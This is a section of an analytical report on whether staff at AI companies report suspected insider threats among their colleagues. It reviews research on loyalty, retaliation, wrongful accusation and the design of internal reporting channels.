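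In 2019 the consultancy Red Goat Cyber Security surveyed 1,145 people in a range of countries, industries and roles. The firm described five increasingly serious situations and asked how likely people would be to report a friend, another colleague, a new employee, a contractor or a senior member of staff. In the most serious situation, the person kept strange hours and brought unauthorised people into the building. Infosecurity Magazine reports that 97% said they would report a contractor in that case and 96% a new employee, but only 14% a senior member of staff.

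Part of this gap may be reasonable. A director often works late and may be allowed to bring in visitors, so the same conduct is weaker evidence against a director than against a contractor. But respondents knew the visitors were unauthorised, which suggests that many were afraid to accuse someone powerful or thought it would be useless. Some coworkers in Wood and Marshall-Mies's focus groups had also noticed that senior people seemed to escape discipline, and one said that seeing this makes people ask why they should bother.

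OODA Loop's *Senior Staff Immune from Insider Threat Finger-Pointing* (2019) infers from a survey that malicious insiders in senior positions are unlikely to get caught even if others suspect them. This goes too far, because a company can also catch senior staff through activity records. The survey comes from a security consultancy, which benefits when companies worry about insiders, and answers about hypothetical situations probably exaggerate how often people would act.

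Press accounts also differ on whether people report friends. Infosecurity Magazine describes a general reluctance to report friends and colleagues, however serious the conduct. In *Insider threat reporting by the numbers*, Berg (2019) writes that people were more likely to report coworkers they considered friends, which surprised him. Both accounts can be right if few people would report any coworker but slightly more would report a friend, perhaps to get the friend help. Neither account gives percentages for friends, so the survey is poor evidence about the effect of friendship. According to Berg, most employees would rather take a concern to the personnel department than to security.

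### What should hold at an AI company

No published survey seems to have asked AI company staff whether they would report a colleague or have ever done so. This section therefore relies on evidence from other settings, some of which should apply to AI companies better than the rest.

Both government and private employees report colleagues less often than they say they would, are often unsure what to report or where, and hesitate to accuse someone senior. Because these patterns appear in both groups, they probably don't depend on security clearances. Hesitating to accuse someone senior could be especially damaging at an AI company, where a research leader may know the methods of several teams. The tendency to explain away a colleague's behavior probably also extends to AI companies, because AI researchers' working habits are so irregular.

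The percentages from government reinvestigations don't apply to AI companies, because they come from interviews that most private companies never hold and that cover concerns such as sexual behaviour and drinking. AI companies that regularly recheck staff in their most sensitive jobs may get better results if they ask colleagues only about conduct related to secrets.

Most AI staff have no security clearance and no legal duty to report a colleague. They might report even less than government employees, who reported very little despite having such a duty. But the duty also made reporting more frightening, because a report could end a colleague's career. A company that can respond more mildly might receive more reports. In MITRE's study of training, holding a clearance made no clear difference to how often people reported messages. This is only weak evidence that a clearance doesn't matter,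 since the study had only 72 participants, all from the same national security contractor.

Breaches are also harder to recognise at an AI company. Classified documents carry markings, so Pollard's coworker had good reason to be alarmed when a package of them left the building. A researcher takes a laptop home every evening, and nobody can tell by looking at it whether it holds another team's code. Colleagues who work from home see even less of each other.

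Relationships within a team could make reporting more or less likely. Robert Giacalone's review for PERSEREC of research on whistleblowing and similar subjects found that people are less likely to report someone they depend on and more likely to report when they trust management. In a small research team, each member may depend on the others to finish a project. Sarbin cited studies suggesting that loyalty is weaker in impersonal workplaces where people communicate mainly by computer, so staff at a large company might be more willing to report people they hardly know.

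The OpenAI case shows that colleagues may see few signs of an insider threat. According to The National's *OpenAI says Saudi citizen arrested over hidden recording device in office* (2026), the recorder was plugged into the back of a conference room television and covered with toilet paper. People who met in the room had no reason to look for it, so they could not have reported it.

In the study of attacks on financial firms that Shaw and Sellers cite, a coworker had specific information about the plan in about 20% of cases. If those coworkers had reported it at the same 39% rate as federal employees who saw theft and similar misconduct, the firms would, by a rough calculation, have had a warning in about 8% of cases. Even if all of them had reported it, the firms would have had a warning in only about 20%.

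## What it costs to report a colleague

A report can hurt the person who makes it, the colleague it names and the team they share. The company gets most of the benefit from a correct report but suffers little of the harm from a mistaken one. This probably explains part of why staff stay silent about colleagues, as researchers have found in government offices and banks.

### Loyalty to a friend

Someone who reports a friend will probably lose the friendship, even if the friend turns out to be innocent. *The whistleblower's dilemma and the fairness–loyalty tradeoff* (Waytz, Dungan and Young, 2013) describes five studies of how loyalty affects reporting, all with paid online participants. In the first, 83 people imagined seeing seven offences, from taking $1 out of a tip jar to a fatal stabbing, and rated how likely they were to report each one on a scale from 1 to 7. The average was 5.32 if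 the offender was a stranger, 5.02 for an acquaintance, 4.48 for a close friend and 4.27 for a close relative. People who valued fairness over loyalty were more willing to report, but the correlation was modest (0.28, where 1 is a perfect correlation).

Waytz and colleagues then ran two experiments to try to change which value people had in mind. In the first, 142 participants wrote short essays about why it is more important to be just than loyal, or the reverse. Those who had argued for justice then averaged 4.98 on the reporting scale, compared with 4.47 for the others. Most of the difference came from questions about people they were close to. For a friend the averages were 4.65 and 3.96, but for a stranger they were 5.48 and 5.37. Participants might have guessed the purpose, so the researchers repeated the experiment with 151 people who thought the essay and the questions belonged to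 separate studies. The overall gap narrowed, with averages of 4.67 and 4.30.

In another study, 135 people recalled a time when they had either reported someone they knew or decided not to. Those who had reported rated fairness as a reason at 7.98 out of 10 and loyalty at 4.72, while those who had kept quiet rated loyalty at 7.55 and fairness at 4.51. Some of those who kept quiet may have been afraid or indifferent but remembered their reason as loyalty because it sounds better.

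The last experiment came closest to a real decision. After writing about fairness or loyalty among fellow workers, 157 people saw careless work that another participant had supposedly done. They then rated whether the researchers should block this person from future paid studies and whether the person had broken any rules. The ratings averaged 4.36 out of 7 in the fairness group and 3.72 in the loyalty group. Participants had reason to think that the person could lose income, but they were judging a stranger they would never have to meet.

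*Punish or Protect* (Weidman et al., 2020) covers closer relationships in ten studies with 2,847 people. In the first, described in *When people close to us behave immorally* (Warren, 2019), participants named nine people, from a distant acquaintance such as a postal worker to a romantic partner, and imagined seeing each of them commit a crime. They then said whether they would tell the truth to a police officer who asked about it. They were more willing to lie for people they were close to, and the gap was widest for the most serious crimes. They generally rated crimes by people close to them as just as immoral as the same acts by distant acquaintances, but many said they would confront the person themselves rather than tell the officer.

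Federal employees told Wood and Marshall-Mies that they would overlook a colleague's private troubles but report a clear breach. But a more serious offence may make people much more willing to report a stranger and only slightly more willing to report a friend.

Later work supports the finding about closeness. *Our Dictator Called Love* repeated an earlier experiment and again found that people protected those close to them, especially after serious crimes. Whether the close person was a relative made no significant difference. *The Relational Nature of Punishment* (2026) reports five preregistered experiments with 2,170 people. Participants wanted less official punishment for people close to them, but were more likely to confront and punish them personally. Young children's actual behaviour shows a similar pattern. In *The Whistleblower's Dilemma in Young Children*, children told on members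 of their own group as often as members of another group after a mild offence, but less often after a severe one.

*Culture Shapes Moral Reasoning About Close Others* (Baldwin, Berg and colleagues, 2024) counts about 25 experiments with nearly 9,000 people, all in the United States. For severe offences, the effect of closeness was about 0.9 standard deviations, which is large for psychology. The essay experiments have less support because they come from one research group and produced effects about half that size.

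Baldwin and colleagues compared 361 Americans with 336 Japanese participants and found that closeness increased willingness to lie to the police less in Japan. On a scale from 1 to 6, Americans rated their willingness at 4.51 for someone close and 3.45 for someone distant, while the Japanese averages were 3.56 and 3.15. Waytz and colleagues had suggested that Asian cultures might tolerate wrongdoing out of loyalty more than Western ones do, but this comparison suggests the opposite. It covers only two countries, so an AI company with staff from dozens shouldn't use it to predict anyone's loyalties.

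A teammate is usually less close than a partner or an old friend, and participants in almost all of these experiments were responding to imagined events. *The power of moral concerns in predicting whistleblowing decisions* (Dungan, Young and Waytz, 2019) used survey answers about real events. Of 42,020 federal employees who completed a 2010 survey, 3,770 had seen illegal or wasteful activity in the past year. The paper compared the 1,764 who reported it to someone able to act with the 1,312 who reported it to nobody. Each one-point rise in concern about loyalty, which included getting someone in trouble and damaging relationships with coworkers, was associated with about 12% lower odds of having reported. Each one-point rise in concern for people outside the organisation was associated with 32% higher odds.

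Fear of reprisal predicted whether these employees said they would report wrongdoing, but not whether they had reported it. Fear may still matter, because employees who cared most about anonymity and protection were less likely to have reported. The loyalty result is also fragile, and became borderline once Dungan and colleagues accounted for how often the wrongdoing happened and what it cost. Employees answered after deciding whether to report, so those who had reported may have come to care less about loyalty afterwards. Most of the wrongdoing was waste, which involves no betrayal by a particular colleague.

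### Ostracism and retaliation

People can admire someone for reporting a colleague and still not want to work with them. In *Peer Reporting of Unethical Behavior*, Treviño and Victor (1992) asked people to judge someone who reported a peer in two scenarios. In both, participants who saw the reporter as highly ethical also saw them as unlikable. They expected people to view the reporter more favorably if the misconduct harmed the group or if reporting was part of everyone's job, but the evidence was mixed and differed between the scenarios. A survey in a real workplace gave the findings some support.

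*Are Whistleblowers Seen as Heroes or Snitches?* (Kellogg Insight, 2024) describes a newer experiment based on a situation that could easily arise at an AI company. Zachariah Berry, Ike Silver and Alex Shaw asked 200 people to read about an employee of a large technology company who confides at a conference that he has been stealing another programmer's code. The listener, who is either a close friend or an acquaintance, reports him or says nothing. Participants thought the listener who reported him was more moral and would make a better leader, even when he reported a close friend, but they also considered him less loyal. In a separate study, 100 human resources students considered listeners who reported the theft more hirable.

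This is encouraging, but the raters were outsiders who would never have to work with the person they judged. The advantage also disappeared when the reporter already disliked the colleague, because the raters suspected a grudge. Reporters gained no advantage from reporting a colleague for being a bad programmer either.

Curtis, Robertson and colleagues (2020), in *Peer Ostracism as a Sanction Against Wrongdoers and Whistleblowers*, put participants in the place of a coworker who learns of a theft and then that someone has reported it. In both experiments, participants were more willing to ostracise the person who reported the theft than the thief. Their moral judgement of the report affected how much they liked the reporter, which in turn affected how willing they were to ostracise that person. This judgement varied with whether company policy on reporting was clear or ambiguous, so employers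 can use that policy to influence how a team reacts.

*Nobody Likes a Rat* (Reuben and Stephenson, 2012) describes a laboratory game in which players lost real money when others shunned them. The 192 students worked in groups of two or three, and the computer gave each of them random earnings every round. They could overstate their earnings to get paid more, but the others in the group saw the lie and could report it. If someone did, everyone in the group who had lied paid a fine of three times their overstatement. Every three rounds, the computer removed one member from each group of three.

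In half of the 12-person societies, the removed students could earn nothing more until a group voted unanimously to take them in. Voters vetoed 70% of those who had reported someone and 48% of those who hadn't. Each group had two remaining members, so if their votes were independent, a student who had reported someone had about a 9% chance of getting into any one group (0.30 × 0.30), compared with 27% for one who hadn't (0.52 × 0.52). Even voters who had never lied tended to reject those who had reported someone. They may have expected to be tempted to lie later and not wanted someone who might report them.

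Students responded to this risk, reporting lies 32% of the time when the computer reassigned people to groups at random but only 17% of the time when groups chose their members. The lies in this game harmed nobody else in the group, so teammates gained nothing from the reports. Researchers might be more grateful to someone who reports a colleague for stealing their work.

Junior employees may suffer more than senior ones for reporting a colleague. Wellman, Mayer and colleagues (2016) found that people see someone who objects to unethical conduct as less warm than someone who goes along with it, but that the difference is smaller when the objector has formal power. Observers expect a leader to object, but a new researcher who does so goes against what they expect of the role.

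Surveys of retaliation give very different rates. In both 1992 and 2010, the Merit Systems Protection Board found that about a third of federal employees who thought others had identified them as the source of a report described threats or acts of reprisal. In a survey by the Ethics & Compliance Initiative, an American non-profit, 79% of US employees who reported misconduct in 2020 said they had suffered retaliation, up from 44% in 2017. Retaliation is unlikely to have risen that much in three years, so a change in the survey or its sample probably explains some of the increase.

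The highest figure for retaliation comes from major corporate frauds. Dungan, Waytz and Young (2015) cite a study of such cases in which 82% of the employees whose names became public alleged that the company had fired them, pushed them out or changed their duties. These cases show how severe retaliation can be, but they are a poor guide to peer reports because the employees had accused the company or its leaders, who had a reason to punish them. A company has no such reason when an engineer reports a teammate for copying training code. Retaliation is then more likely to come from the teammate's friends, or from a manager whose project needs the teammate.

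### What the colleague can lose

A reported colleague who is innocent can suffer many of the losses that a guilty one would at least partly deserve, because the company has to act before it knows the truth. It may suspend the person's access to code and models. They then can't do their job, and teammates notice when they miss meetings. Even if investigators clear them within a month, those teammates may never hear about it.

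AI staff who are dismissed can lose unvested shares and their right to stay in the country, as well as their salary. An engineer granted shares worth $2 million that vest evenly over four years would lose $1.25 million of them if dismissed after 18 months. A foreign engineer on an H-1B visa, the main US visa for skilled workers, generally has up to 60 days after losing the job to find another sponsor, change status or leave the country. A child's school and a spouse's right to work may depend on the same visa.

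An employer can dismiss an accused employee before a court rules. OpenAI fired Abdulrahman Alfozan before any jury had heard the evidence against him, and it probably had good reason to, given what it says it found. But a dismissed employee who is later acquitted may not get the job back. Few companies train the most advanced models, and their staff know each other, so a rumour of spying could shut someone out of much of the field. *The Dark(er) Side of Ostracizing Wrongdoers* (Meral et al., 2025) describes ostracism as a common response to misconduct at work. Coworkers who shun a colleague because of a rumour can do this harm even if the company takes no action.

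### Scientists wrongly suspected of helping China

Mistaken suspicion can do serious harm to scientists. The US Department of Justice launched the China Initiative in November 2018 to prosecute economic espionage and the theft of trade secrets for China. It came to include many cases against academics accused of hiding Chinese affiliations or funding. *MIT Technology Review* examined 77 of the initiative's cases in December 2021 and found that only 19 included a charge under the Economic Espionage Act. Nearly 90% of the defendants were of Chinese heritage, and about a quarter of all defendants had been convicted. The conviction rate doesn't show how many were innocent, because some cases were still open and some defendants were abroad.

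Federal agents arrested Gang Chen, a mechanical engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, in January 2021 under the Justice Department's China Initiative. Prosecutors accused him of failing to disclose ties to China when he applied for an Energy Department grant. They dropped the case a year later, after the department told them it had not required him to disclose those ties. His university paid for his defence, which few accused people can count on. The Justice Department ended the initiative in February 2022. The official in charge said that it had created a harmful perception of bias, but that he had found no sign that prejudice drove the prosecutions.

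Sherry Chen's case began before the initiative and more closely resembles a peer report. She was a hydrologist at the US National Weather Service who forecast floods on the Ohio River. While visiting her parents in China in 2012, she met a former classmate who had become a senior water official, and he asked how the United States paid for reservoir repairs. After returning home, she looked for public information to send him and asked a contact at the US Army Corps of Engineers the same question. The contact reported her to security staff at the Commerce Department, which runs the weather service.

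Agents arrested her at work in October 2014 on charges that included taking data from a restricted government database about dams. Prosecutors dropped the charges the following March, a week before the trial. The Commerce Department fired her anyway in 2016. An administrative judge ruled in 2018 that she was a victim of "gross injustice" and ordered the department to reinstate her. The department appealed, then agreed in November 2022 to pay her about $1.8 million, ten years after the conversation that started the case.

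The person who reported Chen may have acted in good faith. Chen's question about American dams on behalf of a Chinese official was worth checking, and security staff could have learned a lot by asking her about it and looking at what she had sent. Most of the harm came from the arrest, prosecution and dismissal, which the person who reported her didn't control. Colleagues have reason to hesitate even when their suspicion is reasonable, because they can't know how severely others will respond.

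Such cases also affect people who haven't been accused. *Caught in the Crossfire* (Xie, Lin and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 1,304 scientists of Chinese descent at American universities between December 2021 and March 2022. Of these, 72% didn't feel safe as academic researchers, 42% were afraid to conduct research and 61% had thought about leaving the country. The University of Arizona and the Committee of 100, a Chinese American organisation, surveyed nearly 2,000 scientists in 2021. Among those of Chinese descent, 42% felt that the US government had racially profiled them, compared with 9% of the others.

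Frightened scientists may have been more likely to answer these surveys, which would make the figures too high. The surveys also measured fear of federal agents, who have much more power than a company's security team. AI companies still have reason to take the results seriously, because they employ many people of Chinese descent and compete for them with universities and companies abroad.

### What the team can lose

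Researchers catch mistakes early by showing each other unfinished work and asking naive questions. If a colleague might interpret a question about another project as spying, some people will stop asking. The best evidence that this matters comes from outside security, in a 1999 study of 51 teams at a manufacturing company. The management scholar Amy Edmondson found that teams learned more when members felt safe admitting errors and asking for help. She didn't measure what happens after someone reports a teammate, but a mistaken report could plausibly make members feel less safe.

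A company can make this worse by asking everyone to look for spies all the time. In the experiments in *Chronic monitoring for wrongdoing as a signal of immoral character*, participants thought less of people who constantly watched their coworkers for violations, even when the watcher raised the violation politely or it mattered a great deal to the organisation. An employee who reports one serious thing they happened to see therefore has a better chance of keeping colleagues' respect than one who looks for offences. In an interview for Knowable Magazine's *See Something, Say Something*, the sociologist Patrick Bergemann describes how repressive governments control people through neighbours and coworkers who inform on each other. A company has far less power than such a government, but its employees may still resent a campaign asking them to do the same.

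Silence harms a team too. In Reuben and Stephenson's game, students told the truth about their earnings 62% of the time when the computer assigned them to groups, but only 42% of the time when groups could reject people who reported. In other experiments cited by Dungan, Waytz and Young, people cooperated more and behaved less selfishly when they could report each other. Whether reporting makes a team more or less open probably depends on what people report, since honest researchers have much more to fear from colleagues who report odd questions than from colleagues who report stolen code.

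### When a report is worth making

A simple calculation can combine these costs with the benefit of catching an insider. Let *p* be the chance that the colleague is guilty, *B* the harm that a correct report averts, *H* the harm to an innocent colleague, and *C* the cost to the reporter. A report brings *B* if the colleague is guilty and costs *H* if they are innocent, while the reporter pays *C* in either case. It is worthwhile when *p* × *B* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *H* + *C*, which is the same as:

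*p* > (*H* + *C*) / (*B* + *H*)

The table applies the rule to a company and to a friend of the person under suspicion. The numbers are illustrative, in arbitrary units of harm, and no study has measured them.

| Who decides, and about what | *B* | *H* | *C* | Chance of guilt needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The company, about a formal report | 1,000 | 20 | 5 | 2.5% |
| A friend, about a formal report | 100 | 60 | 20 | 50% |
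| A friend, about a discreet first inquiry | 100 | 10 | 5 | 14% |

The company's threshold is low because a stolen model or method would do it so much harm. Suppose it receives 40 reports, each with a 2.5% chance of being right. On average, one is correct and prevents 1,000 units of harm. The other 39 lead to investigations of innocent people, which harm them by 20 units each, or 780 in total. The 40 reporters lose 5 units each, or 200 in total. The net gain is only 20 units.

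Little of the harm from a theft would fall on the friend, so they put *B* at a tenth of the company's figure. They know the colleague's family and visa status, so they put *H* three times as high as the company does. They also have to keep working with the team, which raises *C*. At a threshold of 50%, the friend should report only if the colleague is more likely guilty than innocent.

In the earlier example, where one employee in 1,000 was compromised, a single good warning sign meant a 4% chance of guilt, and two independent signs meant 44%. The friend wouldn't report in either case, though the company would want a report in both. If the friend expected only a discreet inquiry that presumed no guilt, their threshold for reporting would fall to a 14% chance of guilt, and two signs would be enough. One sign still wouldn't be enough, which is probably good because so many innocent people show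 one.

A discreet inquiry lowers the threshold only if employees believe it will be discreet, and anyone who had heard of Sherry Chen's case would have reason to doubt that. The friend also has to believe someone will act on the report. If they think the company will ignore half of all correct reports, *B* falls to 50 and the threshold for a formal report rises from 50% to 73%.

The rule counts harm to the colleague only if they are innocent, but the experiments on closeness suggest that people also want to protect friends they know to be guilty. Suppose a potential reporter counts a guilty friend's punishment as a loss of 40 units. The benefit of a correct report then falls from 100 to 60, and the threshold rises to 67% (80 / 120). If they count the loss as more than 80 units, they won't report however strong the evidence is, because the benefit is smaller than *C* even when guilt is certain.

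The company's own threshold may be too low, because the company may count only the harm to itself when an innocent employee is reported and leave out the harm to the employee. If it used the friend's figure of 60 for *H*, its threshold would rise from 2.5% to 6.1%.

Adding up harms also hides who suffers them. If most mistaken reports concern employees from a few countries, the total harm could look acceptable even though those employees suffer nearly all of it. The rule ignores how a report affects the team's candour and whether other people will report in future. It assumes that an employee can estimate the chance of guilt, but few people could tell a 2% chance from a 10% one. A company shouldn't expect its staff to do this calculation, which is more useful for seeing which harms the company could reduce.

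Besides reporting a colleague or staying silent, employees can look for an innocent explanation or speak to the colleague, as many people in the closeness experiments said they would. Speaking to the colleague is often kinder and works well when someone has been careless, but it can warn a guilty person.

### The value of loyalty

The novelist E. M. Forster wrote in 1938 that if he had to choose between betraying his country and betraying his friend, he hoped he would have the courage to betray his country. Few people would go that far, but it is reasonable to expect a friend not to report you at the first suspicious sign. Loyalty lets colleagues confess mistakes to each other, cover for each other during an illness, and take on hard projects together. It may also protect innocent people, because a friend often knows why someone has been working at midnight or asking odd questions.

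A company has a weaker claim to loyalty than a friend does. The philosopher Ronald Duska argued in 1985 that employees owe companies no loyalty, because a company exists to make money and will dismiss people when that is profitable. An engineer might reasonably ask why they should risk a friendship to protect their employer's lead over a competitor. Silver warns that managers who call their staff a family could lead employees to put loyalty first when deciding whether to report misconduct.

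The main reply to the charge of disloyalty is that a compromised employee has already betrayed their colleagues. They may use friendly conversations to collect secrets, or steal work the whole team spent years on. Colleagues who own shares lose money if a competitor gets that work. Stolen model weights could also harm people outside the company. Waytz and colleagues use the philosopher Richard Rorty's phrase "larger loyalty" for loyalty to society as a whole. Many people seem to find this wider loyalty natural. In Baldwin and colleagues' comparison, Japanese participants were much more likely than Americans to say that telling a police officer the truth was the loyal thing to do.

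Robert Larmer, another philosopher, went further in 1992 and argued that reporting someone can be loyal even to that person, because loyalty means caring about someone's real interests and doing wrong is not in anyone's real interests. This is hard to accept if the colleague is about to lose their job and visa, but more convincing if the colleague is being coerced. An employee whose parents are receiving threats from a foreign official may be unable to ask for help. A report could free the employee from the official's control, provided the company helps them instead of just dismissing them.

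Loyalty justifies not treating a colleague's debts or drinking as signs of spying, looking for an innocent explanation, and raising a concern in the gentlest way that will work. But it is a poor reason to stay silent after seeing a colleague copy model weights or hide a recorder in a meeting room, because the colleague is then unlikely to be innocent and silence leaves everyone else on the team to bear the harm.

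## Internal reporting channels and what becomes of a report

An organisation uses an internal reporting channel to receive, check and answer reports from its staff. Accusing a friend is unpleasant whatever the channel, but the channel largely determines how much harm a mistaken report does and whether a correct one leads to action.

### From the report to the reply

An engineer at an AI company who sees a teammate photographing a screen of training code could tell a manager, the personnel department, the security team or a hotline. Coworkers in the federal focus groups that Wood and Marshall-Mies held disagreed about where to report a concern. Some would tell only a supervisor they already trusted, while others would go straight to security. Some saw their supervisor once a year, and some didn't know that their workplace had a security manager. More than half of the agencies had a hotline,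 but it was mainly for fraud and waste, and hardly anyone used it for security concerns.

For an engineer who suspects a teammate, their manager is often the easiest person to tell, but the manager may need that teammate to finish a project. Such a manager might tell the engineer not to worry, or pass on a milder version of the report, as Jack Teixeira's superiors did. The company then loses the warning, and the engineer has taken a social risk for nothing. The manager might also be the person under suspicion. A company can let staff report to several people, as long as each of them must forward anything about secrets, in the reporter's own words, to one small team.

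That team will usually want the engineer's name so that it can ask questions. If the report is confidential, the team keeps the name from everyone else; if it is anonymous, nobody at the company knows the name. Confidentiality often fails. One coworker in the focus groups said they told a supervisor and nothing came of it, but colleagues found out who had spoken and turned against them.

The engineer's name can come out even if everyone keeps the promise of confidentiality. If only three people were in the room when the teammate took the photograph, and an investigator asks the teammate about that afternoon, the teammate has two people to suspect. The investigator can instead ask about a full month, or look for the same evidence in the entire team's access records. This takes longer, but it helps protect the engineer's identity. The company should also warn the engineer at the start that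 the teammate may guess who made the report.

The next step is to check the report before anyone confronts the teammate. Investigators can find out whether the code belonged to the teammate's own project, whether a manager had asked for the picture, and what else the teammate had opened that week. Confronting a guilty person before these checks gives them a chance to flee, as Ali Alzabarah did, and the whole team will notice if an innocent person is suspended.

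Investigators can also do too little. Officials told Wood and Marshall-Mies that some security managers overreacted to reports and others ignored them. One supervisor struggled with her conscience before telling an investigator that a colleague shouldn't hold a clearance. The investigators dismissed her report, and soon afterwards the colleague had a complete nervous breakdown. A better response might have got the colleague some help, though her breakdown doesn't prove that she was a security risk. The supervisor said she would think two or three times before doing anything like that again.

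Someone then has to decide how to respond. The Intelligence and National Security Alliance, an American industry group, interviewed 13 mostly large organisations for its *A Preliminary Examination of Insider Threat Programs in the U.S. Private Sector* (2013). Only five had a formal plan for handling an insider incident, and three had no plan at all. Without a plan, the decision may fall to the executive who is most alarmed or the one who most needs the accused employee.

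INSA recommends an oversight group of senior people from security, personnel, legal and several other departments. A mixed group is more likely to notice that a supposed theft is really a quarrel between two researchers, but each extra member is another person who could leak a name. A company can limit this risk by letting the group set the rules and see cases with the names removed, while two or three people handle each case.

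Most of the companies INSA interviewed preferred not to pursue criminal charges against malicious insiders because of the cost, the publicity and the chance of a countersuit, even though they knew the person might go on to harm another employer. In AI, that employer could well be a direct competitor. A quiet dismissal also harms an innocent person in a way that a trial might not, because no court examines the evidence.

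The engineer, meanwhile, may hear nothing. Coworkers in the focus groups complained that they never learned what became of a report, and one said that even an e-mail confirming that security had received it would help. If a teammate is still at work after a month, the engineer can't tell whether the teammate is innocent, under secret investigation, or the subject of a report that nobody read. People who suspect that reports are ignored will want to be much surer before they make another one, as the calculation in the previous section showed.

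A company can't tell the engineer everything, because the teammate has a right to privacy and an investigation may still be under way. But it can acknowledge the report within a few days, say when the inquiry has ended, and give the engineer someone to call if colleagues start to retaliate. If there was an innocent explanation and the teammate agrees, the company can also tell the engineer so, which may repair the engineer's trust in the teammate.

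### PERSEREC's recommendations and their fate

Wood and Marshall-Mies advised the Defense Department in 2003 to ask staff for fewer kinds of report and to handle each report better. They mainly proposed a short list of conduct that staff must report, limited to serious and obvious security threats. The list would leave out drinking, debt and marital trouble, which people seldom reported. Each item would come with realistic examples, and ordinary employees would review a draft. The underlying problem, which a government commission had identified in 1985, was that a typical employee couldn't judge whether information was serious enough to justify the unpleasantness of reporting it.

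The department's rules did not promise to protect a reporter's identity. Wood and Marshall-Mies wanted the rules to promise confidentiality, which they called anonymity, to anyone who asked for it, so that only security managers would know the reporter's name.

They recommended helping employees with personal troubles instead of punishing them. Supervisors would, for example, refer an employee with a drinking problem to counselling or treatment before the drinking became a security concern. Some of the officials they interviewed also wanted a "safe harbour" for employees who reported their own problems, so that they would not immediately lose their jobs for asking for help.

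Security managers would have to acknowledge every report and, where appropriate, tell the reporter the outcome. Staff would learn the rules in person. Both supervisors and coworkers in the focus groups disliked online courses. The supervisors missed the live briefings they used to attend in a theatre, while the coworkers wanted small groups where they could discuss ordinary cases instead of famous spies. The department would also record in its clearance database who made each report, and would regularly survey staff about what they had seen and whether they had reported it.

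PERSEREC did write the short list, called the Counterintelligence Reporting Essentials (CORE). It describes violations that are supposed to be clear enough to recognise without judgement. The list was meant to replace the broader reporting duty, but the government kept that duty as well. A directive in force since 2017 requires people with clearances to report colleagues' alcohol abuse, excessive debts, and any apparent mental health problems that might affect their ability to protect secrets.

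Nobody seems to have published figures showing whether reporting rose afterwards. The closest evidence comes from older surveys of federal employees about fraud and waste. Of those who had seen such conduct, 30% reported it in 1983 and 50% in 1992. Congress had strengthened legal protection for federal whistleblowers in 1989, and some agencies had begun encouraging staff to point out problems. The surveys can't separate the effects of these changes from each other or from a general change in attitudes, but they suggest that reporting rates can change substantially within a decade. In security, the confusion in Teixeira's unit in 2022 suggests that not everyone had the clarity PERSEREC wanted.

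### Vague instructions and false reports

Contractors with clearances must report "adverse information" about cleared colleagues, including anything that reflects badly on a person's integrity or character. An article on the security news site HSToday argues that because the rule is so broad, people report according to their own standards, which makes the reports less credible. For example, two honest colleagues can disagree about whether a man who lies to his wife lacks integrity.

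Specific examples can mislead people too. HSToday criticises a US government training example in which a coworker shows off an expensive watch, becomes uncomfortable when someone asks how he could afford it, and offers no explanation. To report this accurately, the observer would have to know what the watch cost and that it wasn't a gift. The coworker also doesn't owe anyone an answer. The example is plausible, since a Saudi official gave Twitter employee Ahmad Abouammo a luxury watch, but many people who own expensive watches have no ties to foreign officials.

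Even the CORE list requires more judgement than it seems to. One item is taking or e-mailing classified material out of the office without authorisation, but HSToday points out that a coworker often can't know what someone else is authorised to do. It adds that anyone who watches a colleague's screen closely enough to find out may be more worrying than the colleague.

An AI company could base its own list on things an ordinary colleague can see, such as a hidden recording device, someone photographing restricted code, someone asking to borrow a badge or login, or an outsider offering money for technical details. For everything else, staff could ask the security team, without naming anyone, whether something is allowed, and an engineer who learns that photographing the screen is permitted would have nothing to report.

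False reports can be honest mistakes or deliberate lies, and lies are probably the smaller problem. In a 2019 survey by researchers at a Swiss university, companies in four European countries considered fewer than one report in ten abusive, and offering an anonymous channel didn't seem to increase that share. The companies were judging reports about themselves, so some may have called an unwelcome report abusive. AI researchers also have motives to lie that many office workers lack, since they compete for computing power, credit on papers and share grants worth millions.

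The same precautions help against both kinds of false report. An investigator can ask how the reporter knows, whether anyone else saw it, and whether the reporter has quarrelled with the colleague. A reporter with a grudge may still be right, so the investigator should still look into the report but want more supporting evidence. The company should punish only people who knew that their report was false. If it punished everyone whose suspicion turned out to be wrong, hardly anyone would report one. The company should also count the reports about each group of staff. If researchers born in China make up a fifth of the staff but half of the people reported, and investigators clear nearly all of them, the reports about them mostly reflect prejudice.

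Rewards need similar care. One of INSA's organisations paid staff for reporting suspicious incidents, and another gave free coffee to employees who challenged people walking around without a badge. The coffee is harmless, because a stranger can settle the matter in seconds by showing a badge. Paying staff to report suspicions about a named colleague would encourage weak reports, which could put an innocent person under investigation for weeks.

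### Whether reporting systems work

The largest study of internal reporting is *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems* (2020), by the accounting researchers Stephen Stubben and Kyle Welch. They analysed more than a million reports that employees of American public companies had made through NAVEX, a large supplier of hotlines and case-management software. Companies that received more reports later faced fewer material lawsuits and government fines, and paid smaller amounts. In a 2018 summary of the research, they wrote that an increase of one standard deviation in reports was associated with 6.9% fewer pending lawsuits and 20.4% less paid in settlements over three years.

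Stubben and Welch explain this finding by interpreting a high number of reports as a sign that employees trust the system and that managers learn of problems while they are still small. The finding would be surprising if reports measured misconduct, because more misconduct should lead to more lawsuits. The AI Whistleblower Initiative (2025), a non-profit founded in Berlin to support whistleblowers at AI companies, cites research with the same finding in its campaign for companies to publish their reporting policies.

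The finding is a correlation, and good management could explain much of it. A well-run company may both encourage reports and break fewer laws. If so, installing a hotline at a badly run company would achieve little. Stubben and Welch adjusted for many differences between companies, but a trusting culture is hard to measure. All the companies had bought a reporting system, so the study has no comparison with companies that had none. Most of the reports concerned matters such as harassment, discrimination and accounting. Lawsuits and fines are a reasonable measure of how well a company handles those problems, but a spy who copies training code may never cause either.

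In NAVEX's yearly figures from the early 2020s, the substantiation rate (the share of reports that investigators confirm) was somewhat above 40 percent. It was roughly half for named reports and a little over a third for anonymous ones. One likely reason for the gap is that investigators can call named reporters with further questions, while many anonymous reporters never log back in to answer them.

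An unconfirmed report may still be true, since the evidence may be gone or the investigator may not have tried very hard. Anonymous reports are worth having even though a smaller share of them are confirmed. Suppose a company receives 100 named reports and 100 anonymous ones, and confirms 50 of the named reports and 35 of the anonymous ones. If it refused anonymous reports, it would avoid 65 inquiries that confirm nothing but miss up to 35 real problems, depending on how many of the people who reported anonymously would have given their names instead.

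These rates would be far too high an estimate for reports of spying. A manager reported for shouting probably did shout, but a colleague reported for odd working hours is almost certainly innocent, because so few employees are compromised. An AI company that expected to confirm half of its reports about insiders would be tempted to find innocent employees guilty.

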